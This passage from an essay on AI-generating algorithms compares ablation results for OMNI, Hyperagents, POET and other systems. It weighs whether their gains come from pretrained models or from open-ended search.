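| OMNI's agent learns 14 of 15 interesting tasks | It learns 9 | Not known for the judge alone; with neither, it learns 3 |
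| Hyperagents improve across several fields | No agent could write the code | Little or no progress without the archive |
| Programs for nine mathematical problems | Probably far more attempts | Independent sampling does as well or better on four |
| OpenAI's proofs of October 2026 | No proofs | Little change, since most came from one prompt to one agent |

The most impressive results in the table depend on the model and hardly at all on an open-ended search. POET and DiscoRL depend on the search and use no pretrained model. Only Hyperagents clearly depends on both, which makes it the best evidence for the shortcut reply, although its gains come from changes to the program around a frozen model. The reply would be much stronger if researchers could not reproduce a result on the scale of the October proofs after replacing the open-ended search with an equal number of independent attempts.

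The column for removing the model has its own bias, because nobody has given a search without human data anything like the computing power that goes into pretraining. The self-play system of Cowsik and colleagues was small and was still improving as its computation grew. If it kept improving at a hundred times the scale and learned to act and not only to predict, pretraining would be a literal shortcut, a faster way to a result that AI-GAs could reach without it. If it levelled off, human data would look more like a requirement, and the algorithm Clune described in 2019 would depend on text people had already written.
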